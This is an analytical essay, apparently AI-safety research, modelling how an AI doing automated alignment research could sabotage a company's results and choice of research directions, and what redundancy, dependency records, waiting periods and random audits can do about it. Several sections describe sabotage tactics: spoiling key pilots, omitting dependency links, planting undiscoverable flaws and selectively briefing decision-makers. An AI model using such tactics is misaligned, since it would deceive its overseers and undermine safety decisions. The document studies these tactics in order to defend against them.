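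The theorems do support a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. Checking only the newest work leaves old errors in place, so a company needs some of its reviewers to recheck the results that new work relies on. It shouldn't leave that job to the model that produced those results.

### Redundancy

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1956, when he asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His answer was to duplicate the parts and compare their outputs, which keeps errors under control if each part's error rate is low enough. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that von Neumann's designer could decide how many copies of each computation to make, whereas nobody plans the scientific literature this way. They also note that his method needs more extra parts per operation as the computation grows, while their model adds only a fixed amount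 of checking per result.

An AI company resembles von Neumann's designer more than it resembles the scientific community, because it decides who builds each tool and how often. It can also duplicate only the few outputs on which many others depend. Suppose the example program builds its shared tool three times and accepts whatever at least two of the versions report. An accepted tool is wrong with probability w = 6.9%. If the versions fail independently, and two bad versions always agree with each other, the chance that the majority is wrong is

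3w² − 2w³ ≈ 1.4%

Adding two outputs to the program's 1,000 lowers the chance that sabotage controls the majority from 1.2% to 0.04%, which protects about 341 results. Producing every output three times would triple the program's cost, and most of the extra money would protect results that nothing else depends on.

This gain, like the gain from adding reviewers, depends on independence. An AI that writes all three versions can put the same gap in each, and their agreement will make the tool look more trustworthy. Even two versions are useful if different models or people write them, because the company can investigate where they disagree. With honest errors, two independent versions would both be wrong only 0.5% of the time.

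The comparison also needs protection, because a single program that compares the three versions is a new shared tool that a saboteur could corrupt instead. But that program is much smaller than the tools it compares, so people can check it thoroughly.

### Records of what depends on what

Brandenberger and colleagues assume that a person who finds an error tells only the people who wrote the few papers involved in the check. They consider this realistic for science, where no central body tracks down all the work that relied on a mistaken paper. A company that kept a complete dependency graph could withdraw or recheck everything that relied on a mistaken result, directly or indirectly, as soon as anyone found the error.

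In the simple version of the model, complete records would remove the thresholds. When n results are in circulation, the chance that the next one builds directly on the original error is at least 1/(2n − 1). These chances add up without limit as n grows, so someone will eventually build on the error and check it, which removes the error and everything derived from it. Errors would therefore die out at any checking rate above zero, even if each check covers only one step. This could still take a long time, because a new result becomes less likely to build on any one obscure result as n grows.

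Several systems published in 2026 keep records of this kind for AI research. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that links experimental runs, evidence, claims, decisions and the statements in a manuscript. When somebody withdraws a piece of evidence, the ledger updates everything that depends on it in one operation. It distinguishes between a claim that needs two experiments together and a claim that either experiment would support alone, which affects how much work a company has to redo. Kumar and colleagues also tested a reconstruction of a simpler method that flags everything downstream of an error. In cases where claims had another sufficient source of support, this method wrongly flagged about 30% of the claims that were still justified.

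With complete records, the ledger identified exactly the right claims in all 815 simulated revisions. Kumar and colleagues then damaged the records to see how much protection was lost:

| Damage to the records | Invalid statements left standing |
|---|---|
| 5% of dependencies missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of dependencies missing | 24.2% |
| 10% false dependencies added | 23.4% |
| 30% false dependencies added | 61.2% |

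Missing links do disproportionate harm because a claim may depend on several things, and one missing link anywhere between the claim and the error can keep the correction from reaching it. False links do harm when the ledger records a second, independent source of support that doesn't exist, because the claim then survives the loss of its only real support.

If the example program discovered that its shared tool was spoiled, but 5% of its dependencies were missing from the records, about 17 of the 341 affected results would escape correction, assuming each had a single direct link to the tool. About 59 would escape at the rate in the simulations, where many claims had more complicated support. Either outcome is much better than correcting none, but both numbers are larger than the ten sabotaged outputs that passed review.

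These percentages come from artificial dependency graphs and would change with a different mix of claims. Kumar and colleagues also ran 13 real corrections from the history of nine scientific software projects through the ledger. It handled all of them, but the developers had entered the dependencies themselves. Nobody has yet measured how completely a real research agent records what it relies on. A company would most need that measurement, because the ledger can't infer a missing dependency.

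*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a system that focuses more on preserving history, somewhat like version-control software. Each claim stays linked to its evidence, failed experiments remain in the record, and each correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one instead of overwriting it. If a company discovered one act of sabotage, investigators could use this history to review the same AI's earlier work, including the experiments it abandoned. Luo warns that passing the system's integrity checks doesn't make a claim scientifically true. The system also can't recover events that nobody recorded, and anyone with direct access to the underlying storage can bypass its protections.

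A saboteur that keeps its own records could omit the link between an important claim and a spoiled tool from the ledger, or invent a second source of support for the claim. Either would look like careless bookkeeping. The company can make this harder by having ordinary software log which files, datasets and tools each experiment loads, and by comparing the log with what the AI declares. The log would reveal a hidden dependence on a tool, but not on an idea, such as an earlier finding that led the AI to skip a test. To find those dependencies, the company still needs someone to read the work and identify its unstated assumptions.

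## Correction time against the date of the decision

Good records let a company withdraw everything that relied on a false result, but only once somebody has discovered that the result is false. The risk to the safety decision therefore depends on how many false results passed review and are still believed on the day of the decision.

### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model gives every accepted flaw the same chance of discovery each month, however long it has been in circulation. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, λ, and it makes the mean correction latency 1/λ. The probability that people still believe a flaw at the deadline T, if they accepted it at time t, is

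e^(−λ(T − t))

In the example program, λ is 1/6 per month and the deadline is month 12. People still believe 14% of the flaws they accepted at the very start, 37% of those from month 6 and 85% of those from month 11. The average over a steady flow of outputs is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

which comes to 43%. About four of the ten sabotaged results that passed review are still standing at month 12, along with 21 of the 49 mistakes. If nobody has withdrawn a sound result in error, 3.1% of the results people believe at that point are wrong, compared with 6.9% at acceptance. (This counts only the original flaws, not the work built on them.)

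Sabotaged results pass review at a rate of 0.83 a month and last six months on average, so the number in circulation levels off at 0.83 × 6 ≈ 5. It reaches 4.3 after one year and 4.9 after two. An AI that continues at the same rate for longer therefore gains little, unless correction slows down or review rejects fewer of its sabotaged results.

### Speed, growth and waiting

Each row below changes one thing about the example program and keeps the total at 1,000 outputs.

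| Program | Flaws still believed at the decision | Sabotaged results (of 10) | All flaws (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example program | 43% | 4.3 | 26 |
| Same work done in 1.2 months | 91% | 9.1 | 53 |
| Output doubles every four months | 57% | 5.7 | 34 |
| Decision waits three months, no new output | 26% | 2.6 | 15 |

In the second row, AI does a year's research ten times as fast, but finding a flaw still takes six months on average, so almost no flaws are found before the decision. The formula depends only on the product λT, so speed isn't harmful in itself. If correction also became ten times as fast, the share would go back to 43%.

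Growing output has a similar effect, because more of the work is recent. When output doubles every four months, more than half of the year's outputs come from the last four months, compared with a third in a steady program. For output that grows at a rate g, the share of flaws that people still believe is

[g / (g + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(g + λ)T)] / [1 − e^(−gT)]

Here g is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 a month. This share falls toward zero over the years in a steady program, as old discoveries outnumber new flaws, but in a growing program it never drops below g/(g + λ), which is 51% in this case.

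Each month of waiting multiplies the number of surviving flaws by e^(−λ), which is 0.85 in the example program. At that rate, it takes about four months to halve the number and about nine to reduce the sabotaged results to one. The number falls this way only if no new results are added. If the AI kept working during a three-month wait and the company used the new results too, about 4.6 sabotaged results would remain uncorrected at month 15, slightly more than at month 12.

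A company that can't wait could instead ignore its newest results. If it decided at month 12 but used only what it had accepted by month 9, about 2.4 sabotaged results would remain and 2.3% of its evidence would be wrong. But it would lose a quarter of the evidence, probably the most relevant quarter, because nobody can test a finished model until its training ends.

### How long correction takes in human science

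The six-month latency is an assumption. The best-documented comparison is the time journals take to retract flawed papers. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) reports an average of 32.9 months for the same 2,047 retracted articles whose causes Fang's team had classified.

The data from Steen and colleagues also allow a rough test of the constant hazard. With a mean time to retraction of 32.9 months, the model predicts that journals would retract 31% of the papers within one year and 84% within five. Steen and colleagues estimated 35% and 83%. Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation equals the mean, and here it is close, at 34.2 months. The model therefore describes these retractions fairly well, though the estimated percentages assume that every paper that deserves retraction is retracted within 200 months.

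Misconduct took 46.8 months on average to correct and error took 26.0, a ratio of 1.8. If sabotage in the example program also lasted 1.8 times as long as honest error, its mean latency would be 10.8 months, and six of the ten sabotaged results, rather than four, would still be uncorrected at month 12.

Newer studies of single fields mostly find the same order. *Retractions in Rheumatology* and *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* report medians, while *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports means.

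| Field | Misconduct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine up to 2012 (mean) | 47 months | 26 months |
| Rheumatology (median) | 18 months | 13 months |
| Brain and nervous-system tumors (median) | 28 months | 7 months |
| Nursing (mean) | 17 months | 28 months |

Nursing is the exception because publishers withdrew many recent papers at once in 2023. The seven-month figure for tumors rests on only 15 papers.

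It isn't clear that correction is getting faster. Steen and colleagues found that retraction took an average of 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for later ones, but slow retractions of the later papers had had less time to appear. In rheumatology, where the data run to 2023, the median time to retraction has not changed significantly since 2000. High-impact journals aren't especially quick either. *Gender disparities among authors of retracted publications in medical journals* gives a median delay of four years across 131 of them.

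Repeat offenders resemble a saboteur more closely than the average retracted author does. Papers by authors with more than five retractions were retracted 52 months after publication on average, compared with 28 months for other retracted papers. Steen and colleagues note that after one fraudulent paper is discovered, an investigation of the author's other work often finds more. In 2011 alone, journals retracted 69 papers by the anesthesiologist Joachim Boldt and his associates, on average more than six years after publication.

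Finding flaws after acceptance gives a company more chances to recognize one as deliberate and investigate the AI's other work. By month 12, each sabotaged output in the example program has a 78% chance of having been caught, either in review or later. If people recognize 2% of the flaws they catch as deliberate, the chance that they recognize at least one during the year is 27%, compared with 18% counting review alone.

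Other researchers may also go on citing a paper after its retraction, so a retracted result can stay in use. *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, a study of 20 papers on the computer analysis of medical scans, counts citations before and after retraction separately. A company could do the same with its withdrawn results by logging every later use. If researchers in the example program took a month, on average, to stop using a result after somebody discredited it, half of the flaws would still be in use at month 12 instead of 43%.

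### What retraction times leave out

Retraction times probably overstate how long a company takes to correct results it uses every day. They run from publication to the formal notice, and much of that time can pass after somebody has spotted the problem. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers ear, nose and throat medicine, suggests that retractions for misconduct take longer because publishers need time to investigate. In an extreme case, researchers pointed out in 2000 that the anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii's data looked implausible, and the retractions came more than a decade later. An AI company can withdraw an internal result the day someone shows it is wrong.

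Daily use may also bring flaws to light sooner, but the evidence from journals is weak. Steen and colleagues used a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, as a proxy for scrutiny. A higher impact factor was associated with faster retraction for misconduct, but it explained only about 1% of the variation. *Retracted Publications in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* found that papers with more citations had taken longer to retract, possibly because papers collect more citations the longer they stand. Neither impact factor nor citation count is much like a team's daily use of a tool.

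Retraction times err in the other direction for flaws that nobody ever finds, because they leave them out. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argues that retraction statistics are better evidence of weaknesses in how science corrects itself than of how common misconduct is. The 131 medical journals retracted about two of every 1,000 papers. Even if only one paper in 20 were seriously wrong, those retractions would have covered about 4% of the wrong ones.

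In the hazard model, undiscoverable flaws limit how much waiting can help. Suppose the program's methods can never reveal a fifth of the flaws that pass review. Then 55% of all flaws would still be standing at month 12. Waiting another year with no new output would lower that to 25%, and no delay could lower it below 20%. If a saboteur planted only undiscoverable flaws, all ten of its accepted results would still be standing however long the decision was delayed.

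### The deadlines of 2026

Companies often have far less than a year before the decision. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October 2026, an average gap of two months or less. If a company produced all its evidence about a model in two months, and correction took six months on average, 85% of the accepted flaws would still be uncorrected at the time of the decision. Evidence carried over from earlier models would lower that figure somewhat, because people would have had longer to find its flaws.

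The pauses of 2026 were short by comparison. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. A one-month pause removes at most 15% of the surviving flaws in the example program, and OpenAI used its pause mainly to strengthen its defenses.

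*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a longer slowdown across the industry. It says that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve their own successors.

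One proposed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. It has also moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial".

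The table applies waits of these lengths to the example program after month 12. It assumes that no new output arrives and that people can eventually find every flaw. The 33-month column uses the average time to retraction, and the one-month column represents a program with very fast correction.

| Wait before the decision | Still believed, 1-month latency | Still believed, 6-month latency | Still believed, 33-month latency |
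|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 43% | 84% |
| 14 days | 5% | 40% | 83% |
| Six weeks | 2% | 34% | 80% |
| 60 days | 1% | 31% | 79% |
| 90 days | under 1% | 26% | 77% |
| One year | under 1% | 6% | 58% |
| Two years | under 1% | under 1% | 40% |

Correction latency matters more than the length of the wait before the decision. A program with a one-month latency and no wait is better off than one with a six-month latency and a 90-day wait. If flaws were corrected at the speed of journal retractions, a two-year wait would still leave 40% of them in place.

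A company may also do much of its testing on a finished model during these waits, which were not designed to keep out new evidence. If it spread that testing evenly over a 14-day wait, then at the end of the wait people would still believe 96% of the flawed results they had accepted during it. For a 90-day wait, the figure would be 79%. A longer wait therefore allows more tests and gives people more time to find flaws in the early ones.

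Research would also continue during Amodei's extra year or two. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. If the example program ran unchanged for another year, the number of sabotaged results in circulation would rise from 4.3 to 4.9, but the share of believed results that were wrong would fall from 3.1% to 1.8%, because sound results accumulate while flaws level off. Using the year to speed up correction would help more. Anthropic is moving more than 100 further staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and they could help with that if some of them recheck old results.

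Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause delays public use of a model, but it doesn't by itself delay the model's use inside the company.

NDTV Profit also describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. Basing the decision on evidence instead of a date is better in principle. But a company that waited until its researchers stopped finding flaws could be misled, because a low rate of discovery can mean either that few flaws are left or that people are bad at finding them. In the first month of a freeze, the example program would find about four of its 26 remaining flaws. With a 33-month latency, it would find only one or two of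 49.

### Whether errors surface before deployment

Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research is less able than other research to find its errors in time. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. For safety, the corresponding test would be to deploy the model and see whether it does something harmful, but nobody can safely do that with a dangerous model, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as evaluations of honesty or experiments on weaker models. In the hazard model, a flaw in the link between the substitute and the real behavior may have a λ near zero until deployment and a high λ afterward.

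They also expect a growing volume of AI research to put reviewers under pressure to work quickly. Discovery could then slow down as output speeds up, which would make the figures for fast and growing programs worse than those in the table above.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments show whether an idea works, and that people have a good record of judging such work. He expects more difficulty with what he calls conceptual research, which people can assess only by thinking it through. But he argues that AI could do a huge amount of the experimental kind and use it to test and improve the methods for checking conceptual research.

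OpenAI's September pause offers a small example of fast automated checking. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and within weeks the agents found previously unknown flaws. However, it is easy to establish whether an agent has escaped, and much harder to establish whether an honesty test measures honesty.

To put Carlsmith's distinction into the model, suppose that AI makes research ten times as fast, so that the example program's work takes 1.2 months. Experiments can expose half of the flaws, and automated checking finds those ten times as fast too. Finding the other half requires somebody to question an assumption, which still takes six months on average. People would then still believe 43% of the first half and 91% of the second, or 67% overall. Automated checking would prevent half of the harm that the speed-up would otherwise do, but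 it would prevent none of that harm if the AI planted only flaws of the second kind.

Human attention also limits how quickly flaws can be corrected. Suppose one of the six months of latency is spent waiting for a person to read the evidence and agree that a result is wrong. A tenfold speed-up of everything else would then reduce the latency to 1.5 months, not 0.6, and about 69% of flaws would remain at the end of the 1.2 months. As research gets faster still, the month of human work takes up more of the time before the decision. The reply to Bowkis and colleagues therefore holds only if AI also speeds up this human step, or if companies slow their decisions to match it. Carlsmith himself counts a lack of time among the serious ways automated alignment research could fail, and he regards restraint in building more capable models as extremely important.

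The two sides also differ over how safely researchers can learn from the models they already have. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch and that testing safety methods on them carries little risk. A flawed method may therefore fail early, on a model too weak to do much harm. They worry about methods that work on these models but fail on more capable ones, because the first failure would come too late.

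A company could measure part of what is in dispute by planting known flaws in accepted results and recording how long its researchers take to find them. If the mean time to find a flaw is six months, they should find about eight of 20 planted flaws within three months. If they found only one, the implied mean would be nearly five years, and none of the waits proposed in 2026 would make much difference. The company would have to plant flawed assumptions as well as flawed code, and the test would not show how long researchers take to find the kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

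## Sabotage of the choice of what to study

Correcting errors faster does not make up for research that nobody did. A program can lose most of its value by studying the wrong questions, even if almost all of its results are correct. The loss is the difference between what the program achieved and what it could have achieved with the same people, computing power and time.

An AI could sabotage the choice of what to study by withholding its best ideas, or by recommending questions that are easy to answer but have little bearing on whether a model is dangerous. It could also make a promising line of work look poor in a pilot, a small experiment that helps a company decide whether to run larger ones.

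### One good direction among ten

Suppose the example program begins by choosing among ten research directions. One is worth 10 units and the other nine are worth 1 unit each, but the company doesn't know which is which. It runs five pilots on each direction, 50 in all, and spends the rest of the year on the one that looks best. If an AI spoils three of the best direction's pilots and the company therefore picks another, the year yields 1 unit instead of 10. The program loses 90% of its value, even though 47 of the 50 pilots are correct and all the later work may be too.

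Whether three spoiled pilots are enough depends on how informative each pilot is. Suppose a pilot looks promising 80% of the time for the best direction and 30% for any other. The company picks the direction with the most promising pilots and breaks ties at random. The AI turns promising results for the best direction into disappointing ones.

| Spoiled pilots | Chance of choosing the best direction | Expected value |
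|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 47% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.2 |

Honest pilots also miss the best direction 23% of the time, so a poor choice would give the company little reason to suspect sabotage.

Three pilots are 0.3% of the program's 1,000 outputs. If reviewers reject half of the spoiled pilots and the same AI redoes them, the AI needs an average of six attempts to get three accepted, well within its 20 acts of sabotage a year. About 6.9% of accepted results would still be wrong, so the earlier count of false results would not reveal the loss.

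Running more pilots makes the company more likely to choose the best direction. With 20 per direction, it would do so 99.7% of the time if no pilots were spoiled and 95% of the time if three were. An AI that could spoil only 2% of the pilots could spoil one of 50 or four of 200, and the company would choose correctly 47% of the time with 50 pilots and 89% of the time with 200. However, 200 pilots would take up a fifth of the year's outputs. These figures assume that the AI knows which direction is best. If it had to guess, it would attack the best direction only a tenth of the time.

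An AI that draws up the list of directions could leave out the best one. The company would again lose 90% of the value, and reviewers would have no false result to find. To guard against this, the company could get a second list from people or a different model. If that list included the missing direction half the time, and the company then recognized its value, the expected loss would fall to 45%.

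An AI that advised every team could lower a program's chance of success by steering them all toward the same approach, and each recommendation would look reasonable by itself. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that when experimenters herd toward the most promising approach, they may become less likely to solve the problem. For example, suppose one approach has a 30% chance of working and nine others have a 10% chance each, independently. A program that puts everything into the first has a 30% chance of success, but one that tries all ten has a 73% chance that at least one works.

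### Real results, selectively reported

An AI can also mislead the people who choose what to study, even if it falsifies no experiments. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that the American tobacco industry used from the 1950s. The industry promoted independent research that suited it, and it funded its own studies but published only the favorable ones.

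In the model, a network of scientists compares two options. The scientists know that option A succeeds 50% of the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favor B try it n times, share their results with their neighbors, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those who favor A use A, which produces no new evidence about B.

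Policymakers start out doubtful about B. They run no experiments, but they hear from some of the scientists and update by the same rule. A propagandist who sees every result passes on to them only the ones that favor A. All of these results are real. Nevertheless, under many conditions the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became almost certain of A. (The averages leave out runs in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer, at most 10% of the total.)

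If B's true success rate is 55% and the alternative hypothesis is that it is 45%, each success multiplies the odds in favor of the true rate by 55/45 and each failure divides them by the same amount. The evidence from a study therefore depends only on its surplus of successes over failures, with each extra success counting as one unit. A study of ten trials has an average surplus of 1. About 26% of such studies have more failures than successes, by an average of 3, so the propagandist gets an average of about 0.79 units of misleading evidence per study in the network. A policymaker gains an average of 1 unit from each scientist they hear directly, and therefore moves toward the truth, on average, only if they hear more than 79% of the scientists.

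In general, if B's success rate is 0.5 + ε and X is the number of successes in a study of n trials, the share of scientists a policymaker needs to hear is

E[max(n/2 − X, 0)] / (nε)

| Trials per study | B's success rate | Misleading studies | Share of scientists to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 55% | 13% | 8% |
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 3% |

This fits the simulations, in which policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the studies were larger and when the difference between the options was greater. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more material. A long scientific debate helped whichever side was already winning.

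In another version of the model, the propagandist runs their own honest studies of B and hides those that favor B. This works best with small studies. If the propagandist ran 1,000 trials with a 55% success rate and made each trial a separate study, they could report about 450 failures and no successes, whereas a single study of 1,000 trials would favor A less than 0.1% of the time. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selecting other people's results is often more effective than producing new ones, and that outright fraud is riskier and often less effective than either.

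An AI that reads all of a company's results and briefs its research leads is in the propagandist's position. If it misleads them only by leaving results out, a reviewer who checks every result in the briefing will find them all correct. Asking for a balanced summary wouldn't solve the problem. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence or two results chosen at random. If a company has a decision due at month 12, its research leads may not have learned enough by then.

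The model gives a company reason to keep a complete record of its results, pool small studies before anyone summarizes them, and have its research leads read a random sample themselves. The policymakers in the model are unusually trusting, since they never consider that someone may have filtered the evidence. Real policymakers could discount a source they suspect, or compare its results statistically with everyone else's. Weatherall and colleagues recommend more work on both ideas, but warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

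### Funding that favors convenient methods

The scientists in that model all test B in the same way. When scientists use different methods, whoever distributes resources can shape a field's conclusions by choosing whom to support. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with the history of antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats.

An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so some cardiologists expected drugs meant to suppress it to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and that measure gradually became standard. When Winkle identified a potentially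 deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. A large randomized trial, reported in 1989, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he received the money. Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone, because their funding made researchers with convenient methods more productive and therefore more influential.

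They tested the argument in a simulation of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. The drug has a success rate of 45%, against 50% for no treatment, but each researcher's methods shift the apparent rates up or down by a random amount. Industry funds researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough, which lets them run more experiments. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer adopts the methods of someone already in the field, and newcomers are most likely to copy the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same methods, because industry then had no differences to select for.

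The way newcomers learn accounts for much of this. Suppose each of 20 researchers runs 75 experiments per round, and industry pays five of them to run 100 more. The chance that a newcomer learns from one of those five rises from 25% to 44%. A public agency might try to restore the balance with five grants of the same size. Giving them to the most productive researchers would fund the same five people and raise the chance to 55%, while drawing lots would lower it to 40% on average. In the simulations, funding by merit also made the bias worse, while ignoring industry-funded work when judging productivity improved the outcome considerably.

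Computing power in an AI company works much like grants. Suppose some teams test for deception with short questionnaires and others observe models over weeks of realistic work. An AI that helped allocate computing power could favor the questionnaire teams by arguing that they produce more results per month. Those teams would then publish more and train more of the new staff. Nobody would have falsified anything, and the AI's argument about productivity would be true.

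In Holman and Bruner's model, the industry knows exactly how far each researcher's methods favor the drug. No real company would know this, but an AI that has run or reviewed most of the experiments might have a fairly good idea.

### The disputed case of Alzheimer's research

It can be very hard to tell how far a false result redirected a field, even long after it was exposed. In 2006, Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a particular form of the protein amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. The journal retracted the paper in 2024 because some of its images showed signs of manipulation.

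Critics argue that the paper revived confidence in the theory that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease, and so helped keep funding from research on other explanations. Defenders of the field reply that the theory was already dominant, that it rests largely on genetic evidence, and that most of the amyloid drugs tested did not target the form Lesné described.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the paper. The opportunity cost is the money the paper redirected, multiplied by the difference between what each dollar would have achieved elsewhere and what it did achieve. If the money would have gone to other amyloid research that was equally unproductive, the opportunity cost is close to zero, however often other papers cited this one. If the money would have gone to research on a better explanation of the disease, it could be very large. Nobody can rerun the history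 of the field without the paper, so the dispute may never be settled. A company can better estimate what its rejected directions would have achieved, because it can deliberately pursue some of them.

### How the loss grows with corrupted results

Mathematicians study repeated choices of this kind as bandit problems. In each round, a player chooses one of K options and sees the result for only that option. Regret is the total the player would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus what they actually earned.

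*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) adds an adversary who alters some of the results. Results lie between 0 and 1, and each option's true average stays fixed over T rounds. The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest alteration to any option's result in that round. An adversary who interferes in 20 rounds therefore has a C of at most 20.

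A standard method tries every option and drops one as soon as its results are clearly worse than another's. The adversary can defeat this method by altering only the first few results, a number that grows with the logarithm of T. The player then drops the best option and never tries it again, so regret grows until the game ends. The three spoiled pilots cause damage in the same way.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the method at different speeds. The slow copies make few of the choices, so they see little of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones. If Δ(a) is the gap between option a's average and the best option's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times

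Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] × log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

The sum covers every option except the best. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the limit to a constant times

K·C + Σ log T × log[(K/δ) log T] / Δ(a)

In this version, corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The method of Gupta and colleagues works in stages of increasing length and uses only the results from the previous stage. It never permanently drops an option, so options that look poor still get a few trials in each stage. The adversary has to keep corrupting those trials to make the best option look poor, so the loss depends on C.

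No method can avoid the effect of corruption entirely. If two options differ in value by 1 and an adversary makes them look identical for C rounds, the player can only guess, and loses C/2 on average. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any method whose regret grows only logarithmically without corruption will, in some cases, lose an amount proportional to C.

Suppose that in the example the best direction is worth 1 per round, the others are worth 0.1, and the AI corrupts 20 of 1,000 rounds. Without the constants and logarithms, the older limit on the loss is 2,000 and the newer one is about 210. The largest possible loss is 900, so the older limit is no help. The newer one isn't much help in practice either, because the first stage of the method would take about 100,000 experiments with the constants used in the proof. The theorems show how the loss grows with the number of corrupted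 results, but they don't provide a usable estimate for a program of this size.

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (2020) deals with a problem closer to the pilots, in which the player makes a single choice after a fixed number of tests. It finds that the guarantee on how close the choice comes to the best option depends on the corruption per test, C/T. Three spoiled pilots out of 50 and 12 out of 200 both come to 6%, so extra pilots help only if the AI can't spoil them at the same rate.

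One assumption in the work of Lykouris, Gupta and their colleagues doesn't hold for an automated program. Their adversary may know how likely the player is to choose each option, but has to alter the results before learning which one the player has chosen. An AI that runs the experiment itself knows which direction it is testing, and can save its sabotage for the best one. The company could restore some of the protection by having people or a different model run a random share of the experiments. (Researchers have since extended the theory to several learners working together, according to *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), which would suit a company with many agents.)

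A research program can limit this damage by continuing to retest rejected directions. If the company in the example repeated its pilots after three months and found the best direction, it would lose 22.5% of the year's value instead of 90%, not counting the cost of the new pilots. To keep the company from finding that direction, the AI would have to spoil the second set of pilots too.

### Who sets the priorities

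OpenAI wrote in September 2026, when it announced its automated research intern, that people still set its research priorities. This limits what an AI can do directly, but the policymakers in the propaganda model also made their own decisions. They reached wrong conclusions because someone else chose which evidence they saw. If AI runs the pilots and summarizes the results, people can make every decision and still choose the research the AI wants.

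Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents make many smaller choices even while people set the main directions. For instance, an agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to present what it finds.

As agents make more of the decisions about what to study, people will find those decisions hard to supervise because they have no clear standard of success. An expert can check whether code runs correctly, but checking a research agenda requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole set is broad enough. Experts may reasonably disagree about those judgments.

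### Measuring the loss without knowing the motive

An AI with no harmful intent may still choose badly because it has poor taste in research problems. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. In another comparison, language models gave more weight to technical soundness and less to novelty than human experts did. People have a similar weakness. In an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, the reviewers gave very novel ones lower scores. A preference for safe, unimportant questions is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

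The company can still measure how much value it loses to bad choices by funding a random share of the directions it rejects and comparing their average value with that of the directions it chose. This comparison is equally valid whether the bad choices come from sabotage, poor taste or bad luck. In the ten-direction example, an honest program picks a direction worth 10 units and rejects nine worth 1 unit each. The sabotaged program picks a direction worth 1 unit and rejects nine worth 2 units on average, so the company would have done better to choose at random.

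The random choice matters because it keeps the AI, or anyone else, from deciding which rejected directions get a second chance. It also matters that the company judges the results by what they contribute to safety, because counting papers could hide a decline in the value of the research. In Liu and colleagues' model, a research community can keep producing plenty of accepted papers while the scientific value of its work declines.

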